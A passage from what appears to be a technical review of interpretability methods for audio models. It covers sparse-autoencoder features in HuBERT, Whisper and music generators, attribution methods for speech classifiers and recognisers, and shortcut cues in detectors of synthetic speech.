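*AudioSAE* reports that over 50% of features recur across random seeds. This holds for speech in layers 10 and 12 and for music in layer 10, but in layer 1 over 90% of features have no match. For Whisper, the paper compares each autoencoder only with an earlier stage of its own training, which is an easier test than matching features across seeds.

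HuBERT and Whisper share very few features. On speech, at most 180 of the 6,144 features (3%) matched in any layer compared. The two networks learned from different data and for different tasks, so they may well divide up sound differently. But even when two autoencoders are trained on the same HuBERT layer, their features often don't match, so part of the mismatch may come from the method.

The team also tested whether the features separate concepts. They used recordings of five speakers saying the letters of the alphabet, and a classifier identified the vowels from HuBERT's layer 12 features. They removed features one at a time, starting with those that best distinguished "A" from the rest, and retrained the classifier after each removal. With 1,152 features gone, about 19%, it could hardly recognise "A", but recognition of the other vowels stayed fairly good until more than 27% were gone.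 *AudioSAE* says that erasing a concept requires removing "only 19-27%" of features, but that range comes from one test on one letter, and the upper figure is the point where recognition of the other vowels begins to worsen.

Erasing one spoken letter required removing more than a thousand features, which suggests that the information is spread widely. Erasing a speaker's accent required removing about 2,000. *AudioSAE* cites work on text models in which removing tens of features was enough to erase a concept such as gender or occupation. The counts also depend on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, the classifier could no longer detect a vowel after only 160 to 400 features were removed, perhaps because the penalty kept it from using the remaining ones. Without the penalty, it was numerically unstable, with more features than training examples.

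### How researchers name a feature, and how the names mislead

The most direct way to name a feature is to listen to the recordings that activate it most and identify what the recordings have in common. But a 20-millisecond frame is too short to recognise by ear, so researchers have to play a longer stretch, which contains much that the feature doesn't respond to. The strongest examples may also be atypical, since a feature that peaks on screams could respond weakly to any high voice.

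Researchers can use labelled recordings to search for features that match a label, without listening to examples for each feature. *AudioSAE* tested every feature at many activation thresholds and measured how well it separated the recordings with a given label from the rest. One HuBERT feature in layer 4 detected whispering with an F1 of 0.6. *AudioSAE* also found features for laughter, sighs and sneezing, but no reliable ones for breathing or animal sounds. An F1 of 0.6 could mean that four in ten detections are wrong and four in ten whispered recordings are missed, so calling this "the whispering feature" overstates its accuracy. A search over thousands of features and many thresholds will also produce some good scores by chance, and it can only find what someone has labelled.

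The team labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme occurred in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. They counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label, which gave an accuracy of 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. Because dozens of features are active in a frame, several can have wrong labels without lowering this score, as long as one has the right label.

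Averaged spectrograms can show what a feature responds to without a verbal label. The team cut out one second of sound around each of the feature's strongest activations and averaged the spectrograms. For two features in HuBERT's layer 11, the energy lay almost entirely on one side of the centre, showing that one feature marks the beginning of speech and the other marks the end. Averaging works for patterns that keep the same timing and frequency, but if a feature responds to two different sounds, the average may resemble neither.

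To name features automatically, the team joined each feature's active frames into two-second clips, had an audio model caption them, and had GPT-4o mini combine the captions. This method found features that no label in the data covered, such as ringing alarms and birdsong. But it described a feature that responds to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had been trained mainly on music and everyday sounds. Joining scattered frames also creates clips that don't exist in the original recordings. In their work on audio language models, Faisal and colleagues avoid this by captioning whole clips, after discarding features whose top clips have too little in common.

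### Concepts in a music generator

Features in a music generator are easier to test because researchers can change a feature and listen to the result. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained autoencoders on two sizes of MusicGen, using about 160,000 music clips. They discarded features active in more than a quarter of the clips as too general and those active in fewer than 1% as too rare. This left 4,697 features across all layers and settings. Half of them came from one autoencoder on the second layer of the large model, and the small model rarely yielded more than a few dozen.

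Some features match established categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others are consistent but have no standard name, such as one for single sustained notes on any instrument. These examples were named by hand. Singh and colleagues compared Google's Gemini with a set of conventional music classifiers for naming features automatically. Eighty people chose the best label for each feature's clips, and their average confidence in the choice was 3.2 out of 5 for Gemini's labels and 4.0 for the classifiers'.

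To steer the generator, they added a feature's direction d to the activations while the model responded to the prompt "Simple melody":

x′ = x + αβd

Here β is the feature's highest activation in its example clips and α sets the strength of the intervention. They then used a separate model that compares sounds to measure whether the music became more similar to those clips. It did for 15% to 35% of the features, depending on the autoencoder. The other features may only correlate with the sound, or the intervention may have been too crude.

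A listening test provides better evidence because it includes a control. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and picked the clip in each set that best matched an example of the target concept. They chose the steered version 66 times out of 100, and the original and a version steered in a random direction 17 times each. The test used features from the 50 that had responded best to steering, so it shows that some features control what the model generates, but not how many do.

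### Features in compressed audio

Many generators produce the compact vectors or codes of an audio codec rather than producing a waveform directly. The codec is a pair of networks that compresses sound and restores it. *AudioSAE* tried its method on the codec EnCodec but gave up. Only about as many features ever became active as the original vectors had dimensions, so the autoencoder had not found a larger set of sparse parts.

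Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on EnCodec, but the results weren't very sparse. Between 55% and 95% of the features were inactive at a time. Even at 95%, a set of 16,384 features would use about 800 to describe a vector of 128 numbers.

Paek and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict acoustic properties from all of the autoencoder's features together, without naming individual ones. They did this for EnCodec and two other kinds of compressed audio. The classifier identified the pitch, out of 66 notes, 75% to 87% of the time. For loudness, divided into 20 levels, accuracy was 56% to 63% on EnCodec and 17% to 49% on the others. For timbre, which they measured only as brightness, accuracy was 17% to 46%. They didn't run the same classifier on the original vectors, so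 it is unclear whether the autoencoder made these properties any easier to predict.

The classifier's weights for a note also serve as a steering direction. Adding them to the features moved a recording's pitch towards that note, and in the examples shown, loudness and timbre stayed largely the same. Paek and colleagues also followed the music generator DiffRhythm as it turned noise into a song in 32 steps. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, then timbre, then loudness.

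Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, steered speech in five codecs, including EnCodec. For each change, such as from a female to a male voice, they selected the 30 features most typical of each group. They set the target group's features to a positive value and the other group's to a negative one in frames where these features were active. A separate classifier then judged the resulting speech. Steering from female to male brought the estimated probability of a female voice close to zero in all five codecs, while steering from male to female worked well in three. Making a young voice sound old, or a North American accent sound South Asian, was less reliable.

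In the codec Mimi, steering 30 random features had a smaller effect than steering the selected ones. Part of this difference may come from how often the features are active, because the method changes only active features and the selection had excluded rarely active ones. Steering also raised the word error rate and lowered the estimated sound quality in most cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that the selected features don't fully isolate the speaker from the rest of the speech.

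### Groups of features instead of single ones

In *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) looked for sets of related features in two self-supervised music models, MuQ and MusicFM. They used the fact that a C major chord raised by a semitone, the smallest step on a piano, becomes a C-sharp major chord. They made copies of each recording at neighbouring pitches, trained one autoencoder per copy, and forced all the autoencoders to use the same feature numbers at each moment.

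Suppose feature 17 stands for C major in the autoencoder for the original pitch. In the autoencoder for the higher copy, feature 17 should then stand for C-sharp major. Lin and Xia compare its direction there with those in the original autoencoder and find the most similar one. If that belongs to feature 402, they link 17 to 402 as the chord one semitone higher. If twelve such links lead back to feature 17, the features form a ring with one member for each of the twelve notes, and a few labelled examples are enough to name them all.

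Both models had rings for major and minor chords. MuQ also had a ring that seems to encode the key. The features in that ring respond to the subdominant, the chord on the fourth note of the scale (F major in the key of C major). In a piece in B-flat major, for example, one feature was active only at the E-flat chords.

### Do features recur, and are they better than a probe?

The main objection to sparse autoencoders is that their features may depend on the random seed used in training. Results in *AudioSAE* support this objection for HuBERT's early layers. Work outside audio shows that whether features recur also depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features recurred across seeds with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256. Statistics from a single training run predicted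 which features would recur, with an AUC of 0.87, so researchers may be able to discard unstable features without training several autoencoders.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones often lie in a subspace that recurs in every run but is split into different features each time. Lin and Xia's music results fit this account. When they retrained their autoencoders with other seeds, the feature numbers and many individual links changed, but they could still identify the chord and subdominant rings under a looser rule for linking features. A group of features may therefore be safer to interpret than a single feature.

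Another objection is that a plain linear probe may work just as well. *AudioSAE* notes that on text models, SAE features had no advantage over probes in several classification tasks. Similarly, in its own vowel test, one or two of the best features were enough to recognise a vowel, but so were one or two of HuBERT's original neurons.

Lin and Xia made the most direct comparison in audio. They trained a linear probe to detect subdominant chords, then used either the probe or the matching SAE features to infer a song's key, counting a major key and the minor key with the same notes as one key. They trained the ordinary autoencoder in the table without the pitch-shifted copies and used the probe's weights to help locate its features.

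| Model | Method | FMAKv2 (mixed genres) | GTZAN (mixed genres) | GiantSteps (electronic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuQ | Linear probe | 54.7% | 48.8% | 47.7% |
| MuQ | Ordinary autoencoder | 56.6% | 48.8% | 47.2% |
| MuQ | Aligned autoencoders | 56.9% | 51.6% | 50.5% |
| MusicFM | Linear probe | 50.9% | 48.3% | 40.9% |
| MusicFM | Ordinary autoencoder | 35.1% | 30.6% | 26.0% |

On MuQ, the aligned features did slightly better than the probe, although they were trained without labels. On MusicFM, where no subdominant ring appeared, the probe did much better. For naming chords in MuQ with the chord boundaries given, the probe was better by 1 to 4 percentage points on all three test collections. Anyone who only wants to detect a known property therefore has little reason to train an autoencoder, though the idea of probing for the subdominant came from the autoencoder.

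Lin and Xia also see value in what the autoencoder leaves out. Probes could weakly detect whether a chord was built on the first or fifth note of the key's scale, but no autoencoder feature matched either role. Lin and Xia suggest that MuQ does not represent these roles explicitly and that the probe assembles them from other information, such as the chords. The autoencoder could equally have missed them, since it keeps only a few features per frame and training favours those that reduce the reconstruction error most. The scores fit both explanations, and Lin and Xia did not modify MuQ's activations to test which is right.

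## Can we tell which parts of a recording drove a decision?

Attribution methods score the parts of one recording by how much they contributed to one output. Probes and sparse autoencoders are of little help here, because they describe what a layer represents across many recordings. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2024) examines a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on Fluent Speech Commands, a dataset of requests to a home assistant. For the request "Turn up the bedroom heat", the model correctly predicts the action "increase", the object "heat" and the location "bedroom". The study examines which words each of these predictions depended on.

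### Four ways to score one command

Saliency is the simplest method. It computes the gradient of the output with respect to every number in the input, which gives 32,000 values for a two-second waveform sampled at 16 kHz. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can be misleading. In an invented example, a model's score for "heat" depends on the loudness of the last word, measured on a scale where 0 is silence and 1 is the loudness in the recording. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the loudness increases from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. The gradient at the recorded loudness is therefore 0, so saliency gives the word no importance, even though removing it would reduce the score to 0.

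Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, often silence, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model's output for the chosen class, i is one number in the input, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the recording). In the example, the gradient is 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 1, so the word gets a score of (1 − 0) × 1 = 1. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the output for the recording minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method built to have this property automatically passes any test of it, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are right.

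Feature ablation needs no gradients. It masks one part of the input at a time and records how far the output falls:

r(xᵢ) = f(x) − f(x without xᵢ)

Pastor and colleagues used alignment software to find each word, set its samples to zero and ran the model again.

| Answer | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
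| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

The highest score in each row belongs to the word a person would choose. But "the" matters as much as "turn" for the action, perhaps because some of the sound of "up" falls within its boundaries, or because a sudden silence in mid-sentence disrupts the model's prediction. The scores for "bedroom" add up to 1.415, and a probability can't fall by more than 1, so the scores can't be read as shares of a whole.

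Ablation fails when two words each suffice for an answer, because the other word remains whichever one the researcher silences. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) silences random combinations of words instead. It then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, which for this command is

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅

where xᵢ is 1 if word i is audible and 0 if it is silent. The weights w₁ to w₅ are the scores. Even so, a weighted sum can't express "either word is enough". Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, replaced the linear formula with a random forest, which can represent such combinations, and located the relevant sounds at least as well on every collection they tried.

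Word scores can't show which aspect of the sound mattered, so Pastor and colleagues also altered whole recordings. Adding noise to the bedroom command lowered the probability of "bedroom" by 0.60 on average, and raising the pitch lowered it by 0.33. For "heat", the drops were 0.29 and 0.04. The location answer depends almost entirely on one word, but it is also sensitive to noise and pitch, which word scores don't measure.

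### What the input, the baseline and the time span change

Researchers must choose which representation of the sound to score, such as the waveform or the spectrogram. In *Explainability for Speech Models*, Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) argue that this choice limits what an explanation can contain. Scores for waveform samples can locate an event in time but give almost no information about frequency, while scores for spectrogram cells can locate it in both time and frequency. They cite a classifier of speaker gender whose highest scores were at low frequencies, where pitch is found.

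Attribution methods can score a different representation of a recording from the one the model normally receives. Wav2vec 2.0 takes a waveform, but Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, obtained spectrogram scores for it by adding a step before the first layer that converts a spectrogram back into a waveform. They also scored the output of the convolution layers, which they call the embedding. The embedding scores leave out whatever the convolution layers contribute.

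The baseline matters just as much. With a silent baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in Integrated Gradients is zero wherever the waveform is silent, so a perfectly silent pause always receives zero attribution. Pastor and colleagues also exclude pauses, because they assume pauses don't affect the classification. Both methods could therefore fail to show that a model responds to hesitation, or that a synthetic speech detector responds to gaps between words.

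Silencing part of a recording can also produce a sound unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may then change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which concerns text models, calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions and the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. Few audio models meet the second condition. The removed part can be replaced with noise instead of silence, but neither is always better. In tests by Bolaños and colleagues, noise gave better explanations for a model that counted drum hits, while silence gave better ones for a transformer that detected speech, music and dogs.

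The third choice is how long a span to mask. Because audio is redundant, masking 10 milliseconds of a vowel barely changes the output. Masking a whole word has a much larger effect but doesn't show which part of the word mattered. Fucci and colleagues recommend scoring the smallest units and adding up the scores afterwards, since models process sound in short frames and may not rely on words. This would show both how much a word mattered and which part of it did, if the scores for the smallest units were accurate.

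### Explanations one can listen to

A heat map over a spectrogram means little to most people, so *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) gives the explanation as sound. If a classifier detects an alarm in a recording that also contains a barking dog, the explanation should be the alarm without the dog, or whichever part of the alarm the classifier responded to.

The method first uses non-negative matrix factorization to learn a dictionary of 100 spectral patterns from the training recordings. A spectrogram is approximated as X ≈ WH, where W holds the patterns and H gives the strength of each pattern over time. A small network then estimates H from the classifier's hidden layers. It is trained so that the patterns rebuild the recording and a simple function of H reproduces the classifier's output. The weights of that function show which patterns contribute to the predicted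 class, and the method turns the most relevant ones back into sound.

To score faithfulness, Parekh and colleagues subtract the selected patterns from the recording and measure the fall in the probability of the predicted class:

FF = f(x) − f(x without the selected patterns)

On ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds, the median fall in probability was 0.113 with the loosest selection and 0.002 with the strictest. Removing randomly chosen patterns lowered the probability by less than 0.0001. The selected patterns clearly matter more than random ones, but a fall of 0.113 often doesn't change the prediction. The small network's top class also matched the classifier's only 66% of the time, and when they differ, it is doubtful whose decision the sound explains. Parekh and colleagues add that the subtraction can leave artefacts with unpredictable effects on the classifier.

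Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, drop the dictionary. Their method, L-MAC, trains a network to produce a mask M that keeps some cells of the spectrogram X and removes the rest. Training minimises

λ_in L(f(M ⊙ X), y) − λ_out L(f((1 − M) ⊙ X), y) + R(M)

where y is the classifier's own decision, right or wrong, ⊙ multiplies cell by cell, and L is large when the classifier gives y a low probability. The first term rewards masks whose kept part leads to the same decision. The second rewards masks whose removed part does not, and R favours small masks. A successor, LMAC-TD, which Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024), in *LMAC-TD*, describe, outputs a waveform directly and so avoids some of the distortion that comes from masking a spectrogram.

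The table gives results on ESC-50 recordings with added background noise. GradCAM, a method from image recognition, uses the gradients at a late layer.

| Method | Kept part alone gives the same class | Kept part alone raises confidence | Fall in score when the kept part is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 13% | 0.25% | 0.07 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 8.5% | 0.17 |
| Listen to Interpret | 15% | 1.6% | 0.11 |
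| L-MAC | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |
| LMAC-TD | 91% | 70% | 0.42 |

The comparison favours the last two methods, because their training directly rewards what the table measures. Even so, when the classifier received L-MAC's explanations alone, it assigned a different class to more than half of them. Mancini and colleagues also ran a version of LMAC-TD in which the network that makes the mask receives only the recording, without the classifier's activations. Removing its explanations lowered the score by the same 0.42, and the kept part gave the same class 86% of the time. The training loss is that network's only link to the classifier, so a method can score highly without access to the computation that led to the decision.

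Two other checks depend less on L-MAC's training. Paissan and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output. L-MAC's masks changed, as they should if they depend on what the classifier has learned, but GradCAM's barely changed. Paissan and colleagues also removed the cells that L-MAC marked as most important and trained a new classifier on what was left. Its accuracy fell faster than when they removed cells at random, so the marked cells carry information about the class.

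Listeners' preferences are a poor guide to faithfulness. Paissan and colleagues fine-tuned L-MAC to produce more natural sound, and 15 people rated its explanations for mixtures of two sounds at 66.7 out of 100, up from 64.0. But the share of explanations that kept the classifier's decision on such mixtures fell from 81% to 70%.

### How much of a recording does a transcript need?

A speech recogniser outputs a transcript, so there is no single class probability to track when parts of the recording are altered. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, get around this by labelling each altered recording's transcript "correct" or "incorrect", according to how closely it matches the transcript of the original. They then search for a small set of 32-millisecond frames that is enough to produce the transcript when the rest of the recording is silenced.

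One version borrows a technique for finding faulty lines in software. It makes 100 copies of the recording, silences random frames in each and transcribes them all. For each frame, it counts the correct and incorrect transcripts when the frame was audible and when it was silenced. A formula uses these four counts to rank the frames. The method then starts from silence and restores frames in order of rank until the transcript is correct again. The restored frames are the explanation. Wu and colleagues call this set minimal and sufficient. The procedure ensures that the set is sufficient, but a smaller one may exist because the procedure never tries removing a frame after restoring it.

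Another version gives each stretch of sound a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other stretches one must silence before silencing this stretch changes the transcript. If either of two stretches is enough for a word, each has k = 1 and a responsibility of 1/2, whereas ablation would give both a score of zero.

Wu and colleagues explained transcripts of 100 short recordings from three recognisers: Google's service, Sphinx and DeepSpeech. When they required an identical transcript, the responsibility method kept about 92% of the frames on average. Keeping that much of a recording does little to show which parts mattered, though it may accurately reflect how much sound an exact transcript needs. When they accepted any transcript with a roughly similar meaning, the ranking method kept 56%.

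They also measured how many frames the explanations for different recognisers shared. With the strict criterion, the responsibility method's explanations overlapped by 98%, but two random selections of 92% of the frames would share about 92%. The explanations containing 56% of the frames overlapped by 74%, compared with roughly 56% for random selections of that size. The smaller explanations are therefore better evidence that the recognisers depend on the same stretches of sound.

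### Do equally accurate copies get the same explanation?

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what determined the output. A method is reliable if it gives the same answer when researchers repeat the measurement under similar conditions. A method that always marked the first second of a recording would be perfectly reliable but useless for explaining decisions. But if the answer changes with every repetition while the thing being measured stays the same, most of the answers must be wrong.

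To measure reliability, Shen and colleagues trained nine copies of the same pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model for each of three tasks, changing only the random seed between copies. The first two tasks, identifying the speaker's gender and naming the speaker, used 12,040 recordings of 40 people. The third was to identify the action, object and location in recordings from Fluent Speech Commands. Accuracy ranged from 99.0% to 99.9%, depending on the task, and copies trained for the same task nearly always gave the same answers.

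For two copies A and B, the researchers took the 20% of positions with the highest scores and computed the share that the copies had in common:

overlap = |top 20% of A ∩ top 20% of B| / |top 20% of A|

They averaged this over the recordings for each of the 36 pairs of copies. An invented recording with ten segments shows how the measure works:

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
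|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.02 | 0.04 | **0.35** | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 | **0.22** | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Copy B | 0.01 | 0.05 | **0.34** | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.21 | **0.23** | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The top 20% is segments 3 and 7 for copy A and segments 3 and 8 for copy B. They share one of the two, so the overlap is 0.5. Random scores would give 0.2 on average. The measure is strict, since the overlap is only 0.5 even though the two sets of scores are almost identical and segments 7 and 8 may belong to the same vowel.

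On real recordings, Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable of the four methods, but its overlap stayed below 50% on most tasks. The main exception was gender, where overlap reached about 70% on the embedding, with wide variation between pairs of copies. LIME's overlap was barely above that of shuffled scores in most cases. LIME had to estimate a separate weight for every 10 milliseconds of waveform, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the effects of such short, redundant stretches are too small and noisy to measure.

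Shen and colleagues summed the scores within frames and averaged them within words, but the overlap on the command tasks still never exceeded 0.6. Small shifts between neighbouring segments are therefore not the whole problem, since combining the scores over longer spans should have corrected for them. The result also counts against Fucci and colleagues' advice to score the smallest units first and combine the results later.

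The explanations were acceptably reliable only when the researchers silenced whole words, and only on the command tasks, where the answer depends on particular words. Agreement was lower for the location than for the action and the object. The choice between waveform, spectrogram and embedding also made less difference than before. No combination of method and input was consistently reliable for gender and speaker identity. The word scores for "Turn up the bedroom heat" therefore come from the one setting in which explaining another copy of the model would probably produce similar results.

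### Tests with a known answer

Reliable scores can still be wrong, and researchers can check them only on recordings where they know what the model should respond to. TIMIT is suitable for checking phonemes because their boundaries are marked by hand. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) ran a phoneme recogniser built with the Kaldi toolkit on one sentence spoken by all 630 TIMIT speakers. For each phoneme in the output, they used LIME to rank the segments of the recording and checked whether the phoneme's own segment was near the top.

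The study compared three versions of LIME. Ordinary LIME silenced TIMIT's hand-marked segments anywhere in the sentence. The second version silenced them only within a window that slides along the recording. The third also used a sliding window but cut the recording into equal 70-millisecond pieces.

| Method | Correct segment ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME | 40% | 62% | 67% |
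| LIME with a window | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| LIME with a window and 70 ms pieces | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| Random ranking | 0–3% | 6–12% | 13–16% |

LIME does far better here than in the study by Shen and colleagues, probably because a phoneme depends mostly on a short stretch of sound and the window restricts the search. The jump from 49% to 86% is partly due to the scoring rule. Nearly 40% of the phonemes overlap more than one 70-millisecond piece, and finding any of these pieces counts as success. Random rankings gained little from this rule, but a method that is nearly right gains much more.

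The hand-marked boundaries show where a phoneme is, which may differ from the part of the recording the recogniser uses to identify it. Neighbouring sounds carry traces of the phoneme, and Kaldi also uses the probability of phoneme sequences. An explanation that points to the preceding vowel could therefore be faithful to the recogniser but still be counted as an error.

Bolaños and colleagues extended this kind of test to whole words and everyday sounds. For a model that detects the word "little", every method they tried located the word almost perfectly. They also checked a common faithfulness score, the fall in output after masking the highest-scoring segments, against the known positions of the sounds. On the drum recordings, SHAP, a relative of LIME, had the best faithfulness score but was the worst at locating the drum hits. The results for listenable explanations rely on similar removal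 tests, and Pastor and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests resemble the methods they evaluate. *Listening with Attention* (2026) tests its explanations of speech recognisers by adding and removing the highest-scoring frames, and describes the results as proxy evidence rather than proof of full causal sufficiency.

We can test attribution more firmly by planting a cue in the recordings. Bolaños and colleagues added coughs to the "happy" recordings in a collection of acted emotional speech and trained a classifier on the result. Its AUC for happiness was 0.943, up from 0.761 without the coughs, so it had evidently learned to use them. Their best method, the random forest with silence as the mask, located the coughs in the test recordings with an average AUC of 0.92. In an example from a model trained without added coughs, the highest scores fell on the word "great".

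### Different explanations or different models?

Shen and colleagues assume that their nine copies use similar cues. If the copies rely on different parts of the sound, a perfect attribution method should give them different scores, and low overlap would be a correct result.

Research outside audio partly supports this objection. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, use the term Rashomon effect for models that perform equally well on the same data but solve the task differently. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) reports experiments on sets of models that usually differed only in their random initial weights. The models in each set performed nearly identically on ordinary test data, but their performance on stress tests sometimes varied ten times as much. For example, some image classifiers were much more sensitive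 to pixelation than others. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), the initial weights had the most influence on how models differed, including how their explanations differed.

Shen and colleagues' copies could diverge less because they shared the pretrained weights and frozen convolution layers. In the gender task, the copies agreed only weakly on the recordings that at least one of them got wrong, so they may have used different cues. But at 99.9% accuracy, each copy made only two or three errors on about 2,400 test recordings, too few to tell whether the cues differed.

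The command tasks provide better evidence, because the same nine copies produced both the low and the high overlap. When the researchers silenced whole words, largely the same words mattered across the copies. Integrated Gradients scores, averaged over words, should have highlighted those words too, but they did so much less consistently. At least part of the disagreement on these tasks therefore comes from the method.

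No such comparison exists for gender and speaker identity. Cues to a voice run through the whole recording, so one copy could rely more on pitch in the first word and another on resonances in the last. Training several copies on recordings with a planted cue, such as the cough, would help separate the two explanations. If all the copies were shown to depend on the cough and the scores still differed, the method would be causing the differences.

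High agreement between models would not make an explanation trustworthy for the task either. Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) show this in *AGRI-Fidelity* with recordings of chickens. They added a constant high-frequency noise to every recording of sick birds and trained four kinds of network to tell sick birds from healthy ones. All four could learn to use the noise, and an explanation that identified it would be faithful to each network and consistent across them but reveal nothing about disease.

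To detect when a constant noise drove the decision, researchers mark the most important spectrogram cells for each network, shift each network's marks by a different random amount of time, and count how many still coincide. Marks on a constant noise overlap as much as before, whereas marks on a brief cough no longer line up. The test flagged 81 of the 121 recordings of sick birds and 19 of the 139 recordings of healthy ones as dominated by the planted noise. It can't distinguish an irrelevant hum from a steady symptom, so it would also reject an explanation that correctly pointed to continuous wheezing.

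## What do detectors of synthetic speech respond to?

A detector of synthetic speech gives each recording a score, and the user treats recordings that score above a chosen threshold as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. Researchers therefore usually report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes and flags genuine speech at the same rate. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, notes that every detector flags some genuine speech, and that speech from new kinds of generator is the hardest to detect.

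A detector's score can be weak evidence even when its error rate is low. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 calls a bank receives in a day use a synthetic voice, and its detector is wrong 4% of the time on both kinds of call. It flags nine or ten of the synthetic calls and about 400 genuine ones, so only about 2% of the flagged calls are fake. The staff can't tell from the score alone whether a flagged call has a cloned voice or a bad phone line.

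Courts face a further difficulty because forensic voice comparison assesses whose voice is on a recording, and a good clone should match. An examiner compares a disputed recording with a known one and reports a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence supports the same speaker over different speakers. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) gave a practising examiner 20 Czech recordings. The four genuine ones received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of the four generated entirely by the commercial service ElevenLabs received 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner flagged neither as synthetic, despite instructions to consider the possibility.

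A detector's score could fill this gap only if examiners knew what it meant for the language, generator, phone line and compression in the case. Malinka and colleagues recommend that a laboratory first validate and calibrate the detector on similar recordings, and otherwise report the recording's origin as inconclusive. Their sample is too small to estimate how often examiners miss clones.

### Shortcuts in the data

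A shortcut is a cue that separates the classes in a dataset but has no necessary connection with the task, like the noise that Madabushi and colleagues added to recordings of sick chickens. A well-known unintended shortcut occurs in ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine and synthetic speech, where the genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained models on only the length of the opening silence and reached up to 85% accuracy. When they removed silence from the training recordings of RawNet2, an established detector, its EER rose from 3.6% to 15.5%.

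Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of a frozen WavLM, with and without the silence at the start and end of recordings, and tested every classifier on both kinds of audio. For classifiers trained with silence, removing it from the test recordings raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. This rise may partly reflect the mismatch between training and test audio, but the EER was also higher at every layer when both lacked silence than when both had it, so the silence was useful for detection. Performance dropped most at layers 1 and 2, which fell to near the bottom of the ranking. Differences between layers on this task therefore partly reflect how easily a classifier can read silence from each one.

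The silence shortcut is present in one dataset and nearly absent in another. In *Evidence Subspace Projection*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons respond to each class of sound in HuBERT and in XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0. From these patterns they computed one direction that separates fake from genuine speech and another that separates silence from speech, then measured what share of the fake-speech direction lies along the silence direction. The share was 13% to 14% on the ASVspoof 2019 test set, but at most 0.5% on In-the-Wild, a dataset of genuine and fake recordings of public figures.

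Training on ASVspoof 2019 produced a stronger overlap, with a share of 30% for XLS-R compared with 19% after training on the more varied ASVspoof 5. The detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 0.25% on the ASVspoof 2019 test set and 17.98% on ASVspoof 5. However, the measure is observational, so an overlap between two directions doesn't prove that silence changes the detector's output.

### Similar accuracy, different cues

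*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová et al., 2026) examines three detectors that share a WavLM encoder but differ in the network that turns its vectors into a score. AASIST uses a graph network, CA-MHFA pools the frames by attention, and SLS selects among the encoder's layers. Their equal error rates on ASVspoof 5 were 4.06%, 5.26% and 3.98%, respectively.

The researchers applied Integrated Gradients to WavLM's vectors and added up the scores within each 20-millisecond frame. A positive total counts towards "fake" and a negative one towards "genuine". They used the average vector of genuine speech as the baseline, so silent pauses could receive scores too.

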